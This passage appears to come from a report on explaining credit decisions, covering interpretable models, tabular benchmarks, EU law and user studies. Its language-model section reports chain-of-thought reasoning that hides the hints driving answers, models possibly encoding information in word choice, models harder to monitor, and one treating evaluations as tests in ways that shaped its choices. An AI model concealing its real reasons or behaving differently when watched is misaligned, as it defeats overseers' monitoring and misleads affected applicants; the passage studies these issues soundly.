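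This argument is convincing for explanations that imitate the model, as LIME does, but it is too strong as a general claim. A counterfactual that the lender has run through the model is true, and so are exact SHAP values for a stated reference. Both are incomplete, which can also mislead people, but a lender can reduce that problem by adding information.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that the linear model could have used race because race is correlated with age and criminal history, whether or not COMPAS uses race directly. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, over half of all forms contain a mistake, compared with about 3% if each form had only three entries.

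A rule list produced by the program CORELS uses only age, sex and number of prior offences. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS. But Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The example is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complex machine learning.

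Rudin cites a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and then explain it. Readable models did just as well on the data as opaque ones, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

One objection to readable models is that nobody has a scorecard for raw text or x-rays, and prototype networks only partly fill the gap. Another is that companies that charge for each prediction would lose income if customers could calculate it themselves. Rudin accepts this and sees regulation as the only solution. A third is that a published formula may be easier to exploit. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should improve only when the person really becomes a better risk, but few lenders could meet that standard, as the example of the loan moved into a brother's name showed. The remaining objections, that readable models are less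 accurate and that they don't stay readable, can be tested empirically.

### How much accuracy readable models lose

Since 2018, the claim that readable models match opaque ones on tabular data has become harder to defend in general, though it still holds up well for credit data. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 for a benchmark that its maintainers continue to update. The benchmark rates models with the Elo system from chess. A model that leads another by 400 points should do better on about 91% of datasets.

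*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) prints the leaderboard of autumn 2026. It includes pretrained tabular models, which learn from large collections of tables, often synthetic ones. A lender would give such a model its past cases and a new application, and the model would predict the outcome without further training. The shortfall in the table is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, averaged over datasets, as defined in *TabPFN-3* (2026).

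| Model | Rating, all 51 datasets | Shortfall | Rating, 13 datasets with numerical targets | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 4% | 2,395 | 1% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 17% | 1,515 | 11% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% | 1,150 | 16% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1,000 | 28% | 1,000 | 18% |

A linear model scores 988 across all 51 datasets. Based on these ratings, LightGBM should beat EBM on about 71% of all datasets and 89% of those with numerical targets, such as prices. Kumo-Tabular should beat EBM on about 98% of all datasets. The EBM figures slightly overstate the accuracy of the readable option because they come from combining several fitted EBMs, whereas a lender that wants a single exact sum would use just one.

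Elo counts wins regardless of size, so a tiny advantage on every dataset produces a large lead. Erickson and colleagues also give results for each dataset. For the credit data, the table shows the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random person who repaid (0.5 for random guessing).

| Dataset | Linear | EBM | LightGBM | Best pretrained model of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
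| Give Me Some Credit (AUC) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.866 |
| Credit card default (AUC) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German Credit (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| Airfoil noise (error) | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Diamond prices (error) | 1,144 | 612 | 519 | 535 |
| Molecular activity (error) | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

On Give Me Some Credit, LightGBM ranks two more pairs in every thousand correctly than EBM. On German Credit the gap is nine pairs, but results there vary by about twenty pairs from one split of the data to the next. A linear model falls much further behind on the two larger datasets, so a lender that requires one gets noticeably less accurate predictions, whereas a lender that allows curved relationships, as EBM does, loses very little accuracy.

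EBM trails by more on other datasets, with an error a third higher than LightGBM's on airfoil noise, 18% higher on diamond prices and 13% higher on molecular activity, a chemistry dataset with over a thousand columns. It can also do poorly when inputs have many categories. On a dataset about employees' access rights at Amazon, EBM had an AUC of 0.842, compared with 0.851 for the linear model and 0.883 for CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. Airfoil noise follows from physical laws in which several quantities act together, and pairwise terms probably can't capture that fully. Loan repayment depends on illness, divorce and much else that isn't in any file, which limits what any model can gain from extra complexity.

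The newest pretrained models are much stronger than those of 2025, so the gap on credit data may have widened. TabArena also splits its data at random, whereas a lender uses data on past applicants to make predictions about future ones. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that tuned neural networks still lead when a benchmark tests models on later data or unfamiliar groups, although its pretrained model matches the best of them on datasets of up to 100,000 rows.

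Some studies are more favourable to readable models. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), EBM outranked XGBoost, a boosted-tree program, at predicting numerical targets. The paper used a pretrained model to choose four pairwise terms for each EBM, which is a sensible way to use an opaque model without relying on it for the predictions. But on TabArena, XGBoost is almost 300 points ahead of EBM on numerical targets. The choice of datasets probably explains much of the difference, since Erickson and colleagues excluded most commonly used datasets from TabArena as too small, artificial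 or otherwise unsuitable.

A lender also has to choose among readable models. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on 137 datasets with numerical targets and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) ranked first on numerical targets and stayed first when the test data differed from the training data, while decision trees fell behind. For yes-or-no outcomes, which include loan defaults, EBM had only a slight advantage, and the other models' results overlapped too much to rank them. Dataset characteristics did not predict which model would do best, so a lender has to try several. Optimal trees were much smaller than greedy ones and nearly as accurate, but took longer to fit.

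All these comparisons hold the data fixed, so they don't measure how much readable models help people find and correct errors in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Because the team could read its models, it found mistakes in the data and false assumptions. Correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

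### When a readable model stops being readable

Part of EBM's accuracy comes from its size. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared it with smaller rule-based models on 40 datasets. EBM had an average of 3,273 components, mostly entries in its lookup tables, which is too many for staff to check by hand. The compact models had between 94 and 140. The paper's two compact models trailed the most accurate models by 0.6 to 1.4 AUC points on a 100-point scale.

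An applicant needs to see only the entry in each table that applies to her. With 20 inputs and 10 pairs of inputs, her letter would have 30 lines, however finely the lender divides each input. That is too many for a useful letter, and if the lender selects only a few, it faces the same choices as with SHAP.

Auditors need to understand the whole model, so the shape of its curves matters. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM's pairwise surfaces are too irregular and have too many sudden jumps to compare with what experts know. Koike restricts each surface to a single smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pairs. A bank could reasonably accept that loss of accuracy in exchange for surfaces its risk department can question.

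Engineered inputs are a less visible problem. A five-line scorecard looks simple even if one line reads "payment behaviour index: 340" and another model computed that index from two years of bank transactions. The applicant can easily check the sum, which is exact, but can't tell whether 340 is right. Counting the scorecard's lines won't reveal this weakness, which concept bottleneck models share.

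### Many equally good models

Statisticians call the collection of models that fit a dataset almost equally well its Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For decision trees, it is usual to define the set by a tolerance *ε* around the best tree *f*\*:

$$R=\{f:\ \mathrm{Obj}(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Obj}(f^*)\}$$

where Obj is the sum of errors and penalised leaves given above. If the best tree scores 0.25 and *ε* is 0.04, the limit is 0.26, so the eight-leaf tree from the earlier example just gets in.

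*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* was the first work to list, for real problems, every sparse tree that scores close to the best one. Earlier methods had found only a sample. Listing them all is feasible because a program can rule out many trees before building them in full. Suppose a tree's score is its error rate plus 0.01 for each leaf, so that lower is better. If the finished branches of a partial tree already misclassify 23% of cases, and the tree will have at least four leaves, it can't score below 0.27. If that is above the cutoff for the set, the program skips every tree that begins this way. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces the trees in order, best first, so a lender that stops after a thousand has the best thousand.

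Rudin uses the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform nearly as well as the best one, to explain why accurate readable models should be common. If the set contains many different models, at least one is likely, though not certain, to be simple. The benchmark results are consistent with this argument. Repayment is hard to predict, so many models tie, including a readable one, whereas airfoil noise is highly predictable, so few models come close to the best.

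The second consequence is that two trees with similar accuracy can reach different decisions about the same applicant, which exposes lenders to challenges. The five-leaf tree is wrong about 20% of past cases and the eight-leaf tree about 18%. They could disagree on anywhere from about 2% of those cases, if their mistakes overlap as much as possible, to about 38%, if they have no mistakes in common. One tree might refuse the applicant for her short time in the job while the other approves her. A letter based on either tree would be accurate but would not mention the other tree. Such a conflict can be grounds for a challenge, but the applicant would have to know about it to raise it.

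Equally accurate models can also give different reasons for the same decision. Zhang and colleagues created artificial data in which three inputs directly determine the outcome, then replaced one of them with a correlated input that has no direct effect. The typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. An applicant assessed by the second model would get an exact explanation of how it reached its decision, but that explanation would include an input that has no direct effect on the outcome.

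Lenders can use this freedom well, for instance by searching the set for a tree that ignores postcodes. They can also search for the tree whose reasons look best in a letter. Choosing a tree this way is less worrying than choosing a convenient reference group for SHAP, because the lender must use the tree it picks to make its decisions.

### Readable models and the law

In the table below, the lender is assumed to disclose the model's terms, because a secret scorecard is as opaque to an applicant as a neural network.

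| Legal test | Short scorecard or tree | EBM with pairwise terms | Prototype network |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Yes | Yes, under a stated convention | Only from similarities to decision |
| Specific to the case | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes, if the inputs are | Curves yes, many surfaces hardly | The pictures are, the similarity is not |
| Usable for a challenge | Yes against wrong data, less so against the rule | The same, if the letter lists every term | Partly, where a match is plainly false |
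| Checkable by others | Yes, even by the applicant | Yes, with the full tables | With access to the network |

Scorecards and short decision trees do better on these tests than any post-hoc method, mainly because the applicant can repeat the calculation and redo it with the correct figure if her file contains a mistake.

Even so, the GDPR, the AI Act and Regulation B do not require a readable model. French law comes close for public bodies, since people can ask how the parameters were weighted in their case, and a points table shows this directly. Rudin complained in 2018 that the GDPR required only an explanation, and might not require an accurate one. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has largely resolved the complaint about accuracy by requiring an account of the procedure "actually applied", but it still requires only an explanation.

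Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stronger would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Equal performance is hard to define, since a lender could keep an opaque model by citing LightGBM's lead of 0.002 on Give Me Some Credit. The weaker rule would require organisations introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. That seems more practical, because a regulator could ask whether 0.002 is worth the loss of a checkable explanation. Annex IV of the AI Act already requires providers to document their main design choices and the reasons for them, so an authority could arguably ask for this comparison in credit scoring once those duties apply.

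### What an exact explanation leaves out

The filled-in points table doesn't show the applicant why a year in her job is worth 5 points rather than 3. The number of points depends on which past loans the lender used, how heavily it penalised complexity and which of many near-equal models it chose. The table also doesn't show whether staying in a job longer makes people more likely to repay or is just more common among older people.

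Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and a readable model does only the first. One of the earliest scoring systems, from 1928, predicted parole violations by giving people points for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant". Anyone could read it and see what was objectionable, but the system included no justification for the points that a prisoner could examine or rebut. A loan applicant who accepts the arithmetic but disputes the rule is in a similar position, because the documents recording the lender's reasons for choosing the rule go to the authorities and not to her.

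## Language models: tests of stated reasons and of internal analysis

A lender can use a language model in a loan decision in three ways. The model can read the application and recommend a refusal, in which case the lender has to explain the model's own output. It can summarise a long file for the loan officer who decides. The officer may then give honest reasons based on a summary that left out, for example, six of the applicant's eight years in her job. Or it can draft the notice after another model has computed the score. In that case it has no influence on the refusal, but its text must match the real reasons for the score.

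### What the AI Act asks of model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models (such as those behind ChatGPT), which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the wording as of July 2026, lists four main duties. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

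The documentation for authorities covers how the developer trained and tested the model and how the model performed in evaluations. Under *Annex XI*, the level of detail can vary with the model's size and risk. Companies that build on the model receive the items listed in *Annex XII*, such as the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size and the origin of its training data. The European Commission also publishes a code of practice with a standard form for recording this information.

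Annex XII does not cover why a model produced a particular output. A refused applicant cannot invoke these duties, because developers owe them to authorities and other companies. Her right to an explanation comes from the laws on credit, personal data and high-risk systems. The lender or scoring company that has to explain the refusal may know little more about the language model than Annex XII requires its developer to disclose.

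Developers are exempt from both documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its architecture and weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A company that builds a screening tool on an open model may therefore receive less documentation, but it can examine the weights. Internal analysis requires the weights, and Annex XII does not oblige anyone to share them.

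### Testing stated reasons with a planted hint

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's output is to have the model write one. Many models also produce a chain of thought, which works through the problem before the answer. Researchers have to test whether this text accurately records how the model reached its answer, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

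1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Repeat the question with a hint that favours a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the answer that the hint favours.
4. Calculate the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In a loan file, the hint could be a note that a colleague has recommended refusal. If adding the note turns an approval into a refusal, but the chain of thought mentions only income and debt, a refusal letter based on that reasoning would omit the real cause.

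In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended their test to 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged it in 70% of them. The rates ranged from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and were almost unrelated to model size.

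The higher figures are not good evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in the newer test, compared with 39% before, and Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. The definition strongly affects the results. The 70% comes from an AI judge that checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while counting any matching keyword gave 83% for the same cases. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 54% and 97%, since a text can mention a professor without presenting the opinion as a reason.

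An applicant would usually see only the model's answer, not its chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for keywords related to the hint. The keywords appeared only in the chain of thought in 55% of cases, in both texts in 32%, and in neither in 12%. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of the chains of thought contained a keyword, but none of the 819 answers did.

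| Hint | Acknowledged in the chain of thought (AI judge) | In the chain of thought but not the answer (keywords) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 36% | 72% |
| A professor's opinion | 54% | 39% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 70% | 55% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 78% | 56% |
| An answer from a stolen key | 79% | 63% |

The keyword figures are rough because the search counted ordinary words such as "source" and "evaluation". But the gap between the two texts is so large that a lender copying answers into its letters would probably leave out influences that the chain of thought mentions.

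*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete account isn't necessarily false. This is a fair point about the models, but it doesn't help a lender much. The commentary to Regulation B forbids omitting a principal reason, and a note that turned an approval into a refusal would surely be one.

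### Other tests of written reasoning

Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a test that changes the factors the chain of thought presents as decisive, then checks whether the model's answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the chain of thought attributes an unfavorable decision to the applicant's two years in her job, an auditor would enter eight years and run the model again. Because the test can refute only stated reasons, an auditor would also need the hint test to uncover unstated ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues also suggest using the test as a training objective, to make chains of thought more faithful.

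Reasoning can also mislead in ways that neither test is designed to find. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes models that need to write a chain of thought to reach the answer, even though the words in it don't reflect the calculation. Researchers can look for this by altering or removing steps and checking whether performance drops as expected. A model could also hide information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning should make the answers worse.

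One reason for optimism is that a model may be unable to use a complicated hint without writing out the steps. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested this on eleven models with hints hidden in arithmetic and other puzzles. The models tended to write out how they used the hint, even when they could have decoded it silently. The paper gives no definite explanation but conjectures that training entrenched the habit. The result is less reassuring for loan decisions, because an applicant's name or postcode needs no decoding. Young's hints also needed no decoding, and the models did not acknowledge 30% of those that changed an answer.

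### What developers reported in 2026

The newest commercial models may be harder to understand from their chains of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a version of the hint test in which a second model reads the chain of thought and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The second model did this less well for Astra than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra's chains of thought were shorter, less informative and more often almost empty.

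The difference mostly disappeared when Astra wrote more, but not on health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra's final answers to these questions cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this test Astra, the newer model, was more open with someone who reads only the answer.

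Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's reasoning remained legible.

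A lender can't easily compare how faithful different models' stated reasons are before choosing a model. Davies and Bearman found that neither Anthropic, OpenAI nor Google DeepMind publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests but measure faithfulness differently, and Google DeepMind does not report them systematically. With several leading models, customers also see only a summary of the chain of thought, so a lender can't run the tests on the original text. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to the original.

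### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Internal analysis looks for the reasons in the model's calculations instead of its text. As in the image networks described earlier, each layer of a language model produces a list of activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to name. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the list into a much longer one whose entries are nearly all zero, and then to rebuild the original from it. In a basic version, the autoencoder computes

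$$z=\max(0,\,W_{\text{enc}}x+b),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+c$$

and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where *x* is the original list of activations, *z* the long list and *x̂* the rebuilt one. The matrices *W* and the constants *b* and *c* are what training adjusts. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding *x*, and the second keeps most entries of *z* at zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature.

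Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. They might call one "insecure employment" if it responds to "probation period", "temporary contract" and "between jobs". The name is their interpretation, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the automatically generated names for concepts. A feature's activity also doesn't show that the output depended on it. A loan officer can likewise notice an applicant's age without using it in the decision.

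### Tracing features to an output

An attribution graph shows how features contribute to one output. Researchers build these graphs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations, while a transcoder imitates how one part of a layer turns its input into its output. A transcoder can therefore replace that part of the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the main steps in building a graph.

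1. For one input text, replace the relevant part of each layer with its transcoder.
2. Add an error term wherever a transcoder's output differs from that of the part it replaces. The new model now gives the same output as the original, but only for this text.
3. Hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the activations. The remaining links between features are then linear.
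4. Calculate each feature's contribution to later features and to the output, starting with the most influential ones. The paper limits this to 7,500 features per text.
5. Remove negligible links, then group and name the features that remain.

The contribution of feature *s* to a later feature *t* is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\;e_t\cdot(J\,d_s)$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is how active *s* is, *d<sub>s</sub>* the direction in which it changes the activations, *J* how that change carries through to the later layer, and *e<sub>t</sub>* the direction to which *t* responds. Because everything is linear, the contributions add up.

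Suppose the contributions to "refuse" in one graph total 10: 4 from "insecure employment", 2 from "heavy debt", 1 from the words of the application and 3 from the error terms. The graph attributes 70% of the output to named sources and leaves 30% unexplained. It also doesn't explain why the model attended to one sentence in the file and not another, because step 3 takes the attention patterns as given.

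Even small error terms don't prove that the names are right, and the graph's perfect match with the original output is no evidence either, since step 2 guarantees it. Researchers therefore intervene in the original model. If "insecure employment" contributed to a refusal, switching it off should make refusal less likely, while switching off an irrelevant feature of similar strength should not. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Hanna and Ameisen used this idea to test whether models plan rhymes in advance. They counted a feature as evidence of planning only if it represented the rhyming word before the model wrote it and affected whether the model wrote it.

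Researchers at Anthropic, who introduced attribution graphs in 2025, said the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. The figure was their judgement of an early version of the method, not a measured share of the model's behaviour. Interpreting a graph also takes a lot of work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* relies on human experts to derive the final result, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation* proposes grouping features automatically to reduce the labour.

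Anthropic already uses internal analysis in its safety tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews test transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge rates whether an internal state is linked to a concrete choice. In 43% of the transcripts, the rating indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result. A lender that found the "insecure employment" feature in a refusal would have the same difficulty, because the finding would not show that the model would have approved the applicant without it.

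### Language models built with readable parts

Some researchers build readable parts into the model from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a language model that makes predictions through a layer of more than 100,000 concepts. The paper describes earlier designs as much smaller and gives millions of concepts as a goal. One of those earlier designs, PRISM, instead forms each prediction from a few learned prototypes, which link it to similar training examples.

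Concept bottlenecks lose accuracy when their list of concepts is incomplete, and a large list should reduce that loss. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes designs that instead add an unnamed channel for the missing information and train it not to duplicate the concepts. That channel can still carry part of the decision. Language models pose a further difficulty because they predict text piece by piece. A hundred-word refusal therefore comes with more than a hundred separate explanations, none of which is necessarily the reason for the refusal as a whole.

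*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) reduces the memory needed for readable features by assigning them with a fixed mathematical rule instead of storing a learned dictionary in every layer. The paper reports a modest loss of performance at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and describes the result as a proof of concept.

Another approach sets nearly all of a model's weights to zero, so that a person can follow the few remaining connections. OpenAI researchers who tried this in 2025 estimated that such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For now, a lender that wants a decision people can follow is better off using a language model to extract facts from the applicant's file, such as years in the job, and then entering those facts into a scorecard. The applicant can then check both the facts and how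 the score was added up.

### Rewriting SHAP values as prose

Language models are easier to check when they only put another model's explanation into words. Researchers compare the text with the SHAP values it describes to see whether it quotes the applicant's data correctly, correctly identifies whether each input helped or hurt the applicant, and ranks the inputs in the right order.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested several language models this way. The two most expensive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, were the most faithful. The two small models got the direction right only 71% to 76% of the time. If errors were independent and each direction had a 74% chance of being right, a letter with four reasons would have all four directions right 30% of the time.

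The errors cluster around particular facts. Directions were least accurate on German Credit, mainly because three facts that SHAP counted in applicants' favour sound unfavourable: having no checking account, having no or unknown savings, and having a credit history labelled "critical". An applicant told she was refused for lack of a checking account may open one, although that could hurt her chances. Groups that have such facts in their files more often also receive more wrong explanations.

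Models also misrepresented facts to fit the decision. In a third of the cases in a dataset on student performance, the three largest SHAP values all favoured passing. In those cases, two Mistral models presented favourable facts as risks. Ranking errors were usually milder, since 82% of them listed the correct top three features in the wrong order.

*How good is my story?* (2024) shows why good results on ordinary cases can be misleading. Mistral Large gave the correct rank 84% to 87% of the time, and the correct direction and data at least 98% of the time. The researchers then secretly reversed the order of the most important inputs and the direction of their effects. The language models they tested often changed the directions back, apparently relying on what usually helps or hurts people rather than on the numbers they were given. A lender would get the least reliable text when its model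 does something unexpected, and those cases are the most worth explaining.

An automatic check can catch many of these mistakes. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), one component writes the text. A second extracts the rank, direction and data for each input and compares them with the SHAP table, and a third sends back corrections. But the checker can misread the text, and a letter could pass all three comparisons and still add that a short time in the job "suggests you may soon be unemployed", which no SHAP value supports.

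A lender could avoid reversed reasons by having an ordinary program insert each input and its direction into fixed sentences. The lender can also check a counterfactual by running the changes named in the finished letter through its scoring model. None of these checks measures how readers respond, and an applicant may find a fluent letter convincing whether or not it is accurate.

### Language models against the five legal tests

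| Legal test | The model's stated reasons | Internal analysis | SHAP values or counterfactuals rewritten as prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | Not reliably | In part, where interventions confirm it | Only as far as the original explanation is, and if checks find no errors |
| Specific to the case | Yes | Yes for attribution graphs | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | To specialists | Yes |
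| Usable for a challenge | As a lead, but it may hide the real reason | Hardly | As much as the original explanation |
| Checkable by others | In part, by changing the file and running the model again | With access to the weights | Yes against the numbers, which need model access to verify |

A language model's stated reasons do not currently provide a reliable way to meet a duty to give an applicant accurate reasons, whether under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* or Regulation B. Article 14 of the AI Act will require human oversight of loan-screening tools from December 2027. A chain of thought can still help a loan officer with that oversight by pointing to passages in the file that she should read herself, but she should not treat a convincing one as evidence that the tool's recommendation is sound.

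Internal analysis can support the evaluation results that developers document under Article 53. Its findings would also be useful in the technical file for a high-risk system, if the file also includes how much they leave unexplained and the results of interventions. Internal analysis can't yet produce a reliable reason for each refused applicant. A company that can use a model only through its developer's online service usually can't perform the analysis.

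Of these uses, only prose rewriting can already help with letters to applicants under Regulation B, Article 15 of the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. The lender would have to keep the original numbers, check the text against them before sending it, and still explain the procedure where the law requires it.

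## Experiments with people who receive explanations

*Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments on how people respond to explanations from AI systems. Most of the experiments that measured acceptance found that explanations made people more willing to accept an AI's advice. Some experiments found that explanations improved people's performance, while others found no effect or a decline, for instance because of information overload. Explanations could do harm if they make people accept more advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

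### What the usual designs measure

| Participants' task | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output for a new case | Whether they have learned how the model behaves | Whether the model is right |
| Find the model's mistakes | Whether they can catch errors | Whether they simply distrust everything |
| Decide with the model's advice | How accurate person and model are together | Whether the advice or the explanation helped, unless one group gets advice alone |
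| Judge whether the model is fair | How fair it seems | Whether it is fair, unless the researchers already know |
| Choose whether to appeal | Whether they challenge wrong decisions and accept right ones | Whether the appeal would succeed |

In the running example, a prediction task could ask the refused applicant whether the lender would approve someone with her income and debt but five years in the job. That person scores 45, so the answer is no. If the applicant had read only that her time in the job was too short, she might well say yes.

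Many researchers instead ask people to rate explanations. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), participants judged whether counterfactuals were understandable, plausible and satisfying. Such ratings are a poor substitute for testing people's understanding. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) asked 438 people to answer factual questions about a loan model's decisions and to rate their own understanding of the model. The correlation between their scores and self-ratings was only 0.33, so the self-ratings accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores.

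### Advice with and without an explanation

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose the correct answer. The effects below are in standard deviations. If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points between people, an effect of 0.52 is about 5 points and an effect of 0.09 is less than 1 point.

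| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the advice. Adding attribution to the advice increased the benefit by 0.11, adding examples increased it by 0.07, and adding counterfactuals reduced it by 0.02, but the differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant.

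Haag's result matters more for loan officers than for applicants, who aren't trying to classify anything. A lender can't assume that officers who see SHAP values will decide better than officers who see only the score. Even if their accuracy improves, their oversight of the model can get worse. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation makes officers 5 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They get four more cases right and one more wrong, so their accuracy rises by 3 percentage points even though they catch one fewer of the model's mistakes.

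### Attribution, single counterfactuals and ranges

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP with two kinds of counterfactuals, those that give a single value for each input and those that give a range. They recruited 236 people online and randomly assigned each to one kind of explanation or none. Participants first saw 20 houses, each with an AI's price estimate, and estimated the true prices. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it 50,000 euros lower.

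| Explanation | Difference in pricing error from the group without one | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual with single values | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Counterfactual with ranges | −0.16 | below 0.05 |

The differences are in standard deviations of a transformed error measure, and negative numbers mean better estimates. Only ranges beat no explanation, but they did not significantly beat the other two kinds of explanation, so Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is too strong.

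In the second part, participants saw 20 more houses without the AI's estimate and had to predict it. No kind of explanation improved their predictions. People had used the explanations to judge the earlier houses, but had not learned the model well enough to predict its estimates for new ones. Predicting the model's output is the harder task, and it is the one an applicant faces when she wants to know how a lender will treat her next application.

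Participants then chose 30 times between their own estimate and the AI's. Those who had seen ranges chose the AI more often than those who had seen no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the ten inputs. Relying on the AI was mostly sensible, since people tended to make larger errors on their own. The experiment didn't vary the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether ranges would also make people trust a bad model.

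The result for ranges weakly supports the explanation cards that Günther and colleagues propose, because the effect was small and the ranges did not help people predict what the model would do.

Other evidence on counterfactuals is mixed. In a loan-decision experiment, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants reported understanding counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. But Reinhard and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Lee and Chew in which counterfactuals reduced both experts' and lay people's reliance on wrong advice. These findings are compatible, because a counterfactual takes more effort to read and that effort may make people question the advice.

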